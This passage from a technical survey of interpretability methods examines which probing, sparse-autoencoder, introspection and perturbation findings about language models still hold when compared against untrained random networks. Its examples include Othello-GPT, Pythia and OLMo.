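Chrupała and colleagues applied both probing and similarity analysis to single moments of speech and to vectors pooled over an entire utterance. On pooled vectors, both methods showed a clear difference between trained and untrained encoders. On single moments, the probe showed only a small difference for one encoder, and similarity analysis gave low correlations for trained and untrained encoders alike. The survey *Visually grounded models of spoken language* (2021) reports that a probe reads phonemes accurately from the picture-matching model at single moments, even when the model is untrained.

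A likely reason is that the sound at one moment reveals much about the phoneme, and random layers preserve this information. A researcher who had tested only single moments might conclude that that encoder learned almost nothing about phonemes from training on pictures. Pooling mixes all the sounds of an utterance, so the encoder has to represent them in a way that is still recoverable after averaging.

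Similarity analysis with mean pooling has no weights to train, so its clear result for whole utterances can't come from a probe learning the task. Its failure on single moments is less informative, because it failed on trained encoders too.

### When a random encoder matches a pretrained one

Equal scores from pretrained and random encoders don't show that pretraining taught nothing about a property. Ray Choudhury and Kalra, for example, probed for dependency links with a linear probe after removing repeated items. Pretrained BERT scored 64.5% and random BERT 63.1%, while random RoBERTa scored slightly higher than pretrained RoBERTa, 64.2% to 63.9%.

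The probe receives the average of the two words' vectors, x and y. For any weights w, a linear probe then computes

w · (x + y)/2 = (w · x)/2 + (w · y)/2

In a linear probe on the average of two word vectors, each word contributes separately, so the probe can't check whether the words fit together. A probe with a hidden layer can, and BERT's gain over the random baseline grows to 6.7 points. Hewitt and Manning's structural probe, which compares the vectors directly, recovers about 80% of the links from BERT. Pretraining had therefore made the links recoverable, though not by a linear probe on an average.

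Plentiful labels can hide the effect of training as well, as in Zhang and Bowman's tagging experiments. A set of probes can also fail to detect what a model is learning. When Conneau and colleagues trained their encoders to translate, most probing scores stopped improving early, but translation quality kept rising.

### When a pretrained encoder scores higher

A gain over random shows that pretraining made a property easier for the probe to predict, but not that the model uses the property. The probe may rely on features that correlate with it, such as the neighbouring words in Kunz and Kuhlmann's hypothesis. Even if the vectors represent the property itself, the model's later layers may not use it.

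Information that a probe can extract from sentence vectors isn't always useful for applied tasks. Conneau and colleagues compared more than 40 sets of sentence vectors and found that those that best predicted sentence length tended to do worse on most applied tasks. Training as an autoencoder raised BiLSTM-max's score on length from 73.3% to 99.1%, but length is of little use in classifying film reviews.

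To find out whether a model uses a property, researchers have to intervene. For example, they can change the part of a vector that seems to represent tense and check whether the model's next words change from past to present. An untrained network is a useful control for interventions too, because Sutter and colleagues' most flexible causal tests succeeded even on models that couldn't do the task.

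## Which claims about large language models survive a test on untrained networks?

The experiments above mostly concern grammar in encoders built between 2018 and 2021. Researchers have since made bolder claims about language models, for example that they represent where cities are, keep track of a game board or can report changes to their own activations. These claims rest at least partly on information read from a network's internal vectors, so researchers can also test them on untrained networks if they have access to the weights. The models below range from a small network trained on board games to an open language model with 32 billion parameters.

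### Where places are on the map

Gurnee and Tegmark (2024) claimed that language models learn linear representations of space, because a linear probe can predict a place's latitude and longitude from the vectors for its name. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* repeated one of their experiments on Pythia-160M, a small open model. The researchers averaged the vectors of each name's tokens at every layer and fitted a linear regression to the coordinates. They scored it by

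R² = 1 − (sum of squared errors) / (sum of squared deviations from the average location)

A probe that always guesses the average location scores about 0, and a perfect one scores 1. The baseline was 100 random contextualizers.

A probe on layer 0 alone predicts the coordinates with an R² of about 0.45. The random layers reduce this to about 0.38 by the last layer. The embeddings probably do so well because some parts of names, such as *San* or *-ville*, are regional. Pretraining may have taught the embeddings more than that, so measuring how much a probe can get from recurring name parts alone would require a fully random model.

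The final pretrained layers score about 25 standard deviations above the random copies, so the difference isn't luck. But this figure depends on the small spread among the random copies, and the paper describes the trained layers' improvement as slight. The paper also concludes that the model learns to encode space beyond what the embeddings contain. The right comparison for that conclusion is layer 0, because a network that passed its embeddings through unchanged would score 0.45, which is already 0.07 above the random copies.

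The test leaves intact the claim that Pythia's vectors contain readable coordinates, but it considerably weakens the claim that the model's layers compute where places are, at least for a model of this size.

### The state of an Othello board

In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on a board of 64 tiles, and a move flips any opposing discs it traps in a line. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer transformer, Othello-GPT, to predict legal moves from lists of earlier moves, without giving it the rules or a picture of the board. After training on 20 million random games, its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% for the untrained network.

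To test their claim that the model represents the board, they trained probes to predict whether each tile was empty, black or white. The table gives the percentage of wrong answers at each network's best layer.

| Probe | Always guessing "empty" | Untrained network | Trained network | Gain over random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 47.1 | 26.7 | 20.4 | 6.3 |
| One hidden layer | 47.1 | 25.4 | 1.7 | 23.7 |

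Probes on the untrained network beat the constant guess by a wide margin because a tile stays occupied once someone has played there. Random layers preserve the list of moves, so a probe can use it to tell which tiles are empty. Colour is harder because any later move can flip a disc. A probe that identified every empty tile and guessed the colour of the others at random would be wrong on about 23.5% of tiles. Both probes on the untrained network do slightly worse than that, so they show little sign of tracking colour. The nonlinear probe on the trained network must be tracking it.

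The linear probe's gain was small because its labels were poorly chosen. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) labelled each disc by whether it belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent, instead of by whether it was black or white. A linear probe then reached 99.6% accuracy on the same trained model, up from about 75% with the black and white labels.

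Their random baseline, however, is not usable. It scores 34% to 37%, while guessing the most likely state of each tile at each point in the game, without any network, scores 61.8%. A properly trained probe should at least match a constant guess, so something probably went wrong in fitting or scoring this one. The 71% to 73% accuracy of the linear probe on Li and colleagues' untrained network is more plausible. Their nonlinear probe partly substitutes for the missing baseline, because it could in principle have used the position in the game to convert between the two ways of labelling discs, but it still got a quarter of the tiles wrong.

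Two further results support the claim. A version of Othello-GPT trained on a much smaller set of championship games made illegal predictions 5.17% of the time, and the nonlinear probe's lowest error on it was 9.4%, so the board was harder to read from the model that had learned the game less well. Nanda and colleagues also edited the vectors to change a disc's owner, then compared the model's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. The edit reduced the average number of errors from 2.72 to 0.10, so the model uses the information that the probe reads. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025) extended the claim to seven language models, including LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5, and found that they learned very similar board features.

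### Which sentence did the experimenter alter?

Some researchers test introspection by changing a model's activations and asking it what changed. *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* examines a version in which the model reads nine numbered sentences and has to name the one that was altered. The experimenter alters a sentence by adding the same vector to the model's activations at every word in it. If the model succeeds, it may have some access to its own internal computation.

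The study trained a linear probe to identify the sentence from the model's activations. With a strong injection into OLMo 3 32B, the probe was 37.2% accurate before any pretraining, compared with 11.3% for shuffled labels and 11.1% for chance. After 8.4 billion training tokens, the probe's accuracy was 98.3%, while the model's own answers were still at chance. The fully trained base model answered correctly 89.6% of the time.

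A second experiment removed the instructions and the question. The researchers built three random networks with OLMo's architecture, injected a new random direction at layer 6 in each trial, and read layer 24 at tokens after the list. The table shows probe accuracy immediately after the list and 256 tokens later. Strength is the injected vector's length divided by that of a typical activation.

| Strength | Random, after the list | Random, 256 tokens later | Pretrained, after the list | Pretrained, 256 tokens later |
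|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11.5 | 10.9 | 14.3 | 14.1 |
| 1 | 12.2 | 11.5 | 24.3 | 13.5 |
| 2 | 16.9 | 13.5 | 50.7 | 14.1 |
| 4 | 27.4 | 19.1 | 53.0 | 14.8 |
| 8 | 31.5 | 21.5 | 48.1 | 14.3 |

Each figure comes from 540 trials, so a score near chance has a standard error of about 1.4 points. A probe on the random networks therefore does not reliably detect anything at strength 1, and even at strength 8 it is wrong more than two thirds of the time. Still, all planned tests at strengths 4 and 8 were significant. By the study's estimate, an earlier experiment by Hahami and colleagues, in which a Llama model located 88% of injections, used a strength of about 2.

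A random network can pass probably because a token can attend only to earlier tokens. An injection into sentence 2 therefore affects the seven sentences after it, while an injection into sentence 8 affects only one. Untrained attention averages over the whole list, so the mixture of altered and unaltered text that later tokens receive depends on which sentence received the injection. The probe can't learn to recognize the injected vector itself, because its direction changes in every trial. The length of the final activation doesn't reveal the answer either, since a baseline that used only length scored near chance.

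The study doesn't test this explanation directly, but some of its controls are consistent with it. When the researchers blocked attention to the altered words after layer 6, the effect on later tokens disappeared. Probes trained on numbered lists scored 20.6% to 28.9% on new numbered text but only 11.1% to 12.2% after the researchers removed the numbering, which also shortened the list. If the explanation is right, when the probe is wrong, it should mostly pick sentences next to the altered one.

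The pretrained scores 256 tokens later are surprisingly below the random ones at strengths 4 and 8, and close to the pretrained score without an injection. Trained attention may give little weight to a distant, irrelevant sentence, while near-uniform attention still includes it. The study draws no conclusion from this comparison because the pretrained scores at strength 0 are unexplained.

None of this rules out introspection, since the trained network can usually answer the question and an untrained one can't. But the answer may depend only on a trace that the architecture already carries to later tokens. If so, success at this task is weak evidence that a model can report on other parts of its computation, such as its reasons for an answer.

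### Sparse autoencoders on random transformers

A sparse autoencoder is a network that rewrites each of a model's internal vectors as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. Researchers hope each entry, called a latent, corresponds to one understandable concept.

There are far too many latents to inspect by hand, so researchers often use a language model to interpret them. The model reads passages in which a latent is active and writes an explanation of the latent. It then uses the explanation to judge whether the marked words in a passage are where the latent was active. If its judgments are accurate, the latent gets a high interpretability score.

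In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared each trained model with its original initialization, a fully random version and a random contextualizer. For the last two, they drew random weights with the same mean and variance as the trained ones. The interpretability scores of the trained and random versions overlapped in the largest model, but the random versions scored relatively low in the smallest.

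Another control kept the trained weights but gave a token a new random vector every time it occurred, and the interpretability score fell almost to chance. The random networks' high scores evidently depend on a word keeping the same vector. A latent that is active only on *Tuesday* is easy to explain and check, and random layers preserve enough word identity for an autoencoder to find such latents. The autoencoder's dictionary for the largest model has 262,144 entries, about five for every token in Pythia's vocabulary. For the smallest model it has 32,768, fewer than one per token, which may help explain why the random versions did worse at that size.

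Heap and colleagues also suggest that text is already sparse, because only a few of the many possible concepts occur at any point. Suppose that an input vector is x = Dz + ε, where z has few nonzero entries, the columns of D are the directions for each concept, and ε is noise. A random matrix W turns it into

Wx = (WD)z + Wε

The directions have changed, but z is as sparse as before, so we can also use an autoencoder to look for it in the random network. In toy experiments, random networks also seemed to make some inputs sparser. The researchers have not determined which effect matters more in transformers.

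Trained and random models do differ in the kind of latents they produce. In trained models, each latent's activity was spread over a wider range of tokens in later layers, while in random models the spread stayed low. Heap and colleagues explicitly do not claim that autoencoders find nothing extra in trained models. Their result undermines the use of a high average interpretability score as evidence of learned concepts, but claims about particular latents need separate tests.

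### Concepts in the signs of single dimensions

Nalagatla, Evana and Zhang (2026), in *The Signs Were Always There*, present a method that they say random networks do not pass. They claim that concepts such as animals or currencies are readable from whether individual numbers in a vector are positive or negative. If a number is positive for a share a of the concept's words and a share b of all other words, its score is

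(1 + |a − b|) / 2

The threshold for counting as readable is a score of 0.75, which a number gets if, for example, it is positive for 90% of animal words and 40% of other words. In the trained models, nearly all of 175 concepts had at least one number that reached this threshold. In randomly initialized versions, no concepts did in Qwen 3.5-4B or Gemma 3-4B, and 11 did in Mistral 7B.

The average scores in the random models were 0.608, 0.603 and 0.679. Random sets of 50 words in the trained models can reach about 0.63 to 0.65 by luck, because the method picks the best of thousands of numbers. The first two scores are no better than chance, and only Mistral's 0.679 needs another explanation. The control used a single random seed. Its scores for the trained models are also lower than those in the main results (0.763 instead of 0.877 for Gemma), but the gap between trained and random models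 is clear with either set of scores.

Nalagatla and colleagues write that the problem with sparse autoencoders does not carry over to their method. The two results are compatible because a latent for one token counts as a success for an autoencoder, while dozens of different words must agree to pass the sign test. With random embeddings, they agree only by chance.

The control supports the claim that training creates these sign patterns, but not that the layers create them, because it randomized the embeddings and the layers together. The trained embeddings alone already pass the threshold for all 175 concepts in Gemma and Qwen 3.5-4B, so random layers on top of trained embeddings might pass as well.

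### Teaching a model one wrong word

In *Perturbation*, Rozner and Shain (2026) fine-tune a model for a few steps on one deliberately wrong example, such as "A glam quacks" instead of "A duck quacks", rather than reading its vectors. They then measure how much more likely *glam* has become, relative to *duck*, in other sentences. If the change spreads to other sentences about the bird but not to those about ducking out of the way, the model treats the two uses of *duck* as different words. The method has no labels from which to learn that distinction.

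One test used the ending *-er*, which has different functions in *teacher* and *taller*. The score is 0.5 if changes spread as much between the two groups as within them, and 1 if the groups separate perfectly. Five trained models scored 0.737 to 0.889, and their untrained versions scored 0.514 to 0.537. In a test on the senses of 20 ambiguous nouns, the trained models scored 0.692 to 0.871 and the untrained ones 0.502 to 0.563.

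The paper states that the method finds no structure in untrained models, but the method does detect shared tokens. In untrained RoBERTa-large, a change spread strongly between words that shared a token, with an average effect of 2.6 within a group and 3.3 between groups. Without a shared token, the effects were close to zero. This is expected because fine-tuning alters the token's embedding. The untrained scores stay near 0.5 only because shared tokens don't match the division between the two groups, though they might in another dataset.

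A test of syntax shows why an untrained baseline isn't always enough. In "I know who the man liked", *who* is the object of *liked*, which leaves a gap after the verb. Rozner and Shain changed how Pythia-1.4B continued one such sentence and looked for effects on other constructions with a gap. The untrained model showed none. After 512 training steps, the change spread to those constructions, but it spread about equally to nearly identical sentences without a gap, such as "I know that the man liked". The model didn't clearly separate the two until around step 2,000. At step 512, a comparison with random weights alone would have wrongly suggested that the model had already learned about gaps.

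### Why some claims held and others shrank

Claims weakened when the tokens and their order were enough to produce part of the result. A place name contains clues to its region, a latent for *Tuesday* needs only a stable vector for that word, and an injection into one sentence affects only the text after it. Random networks preserve all of this. But the colour of an Othello disc depends on interactions among many moves, and probes could not recover it from an untrained network. Random weights also don't give two different animal words similar representations.

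The sign scores and the perturbation method can learn little or nothing about the task from labels, so they rarely find a concept in a random network. This protects against false positives, but their failure on random weights doesn't show that the information is missing, because a flexible probe with enough labels might still recover it.

Whether a claim survives the test can depend on its wording. Pythia encodes where places are, but much of that information is in its embeddings. OLMo can identify an altered sentence, but the trace it may be using exists before training. The test can also make a claim look weaker than it is. With the linear probe for black and white, Othello-GPT's gain over a random network was only 6.3 points, and a researcher who stopped there could have dismissed a claim that later evidence strongly supported.
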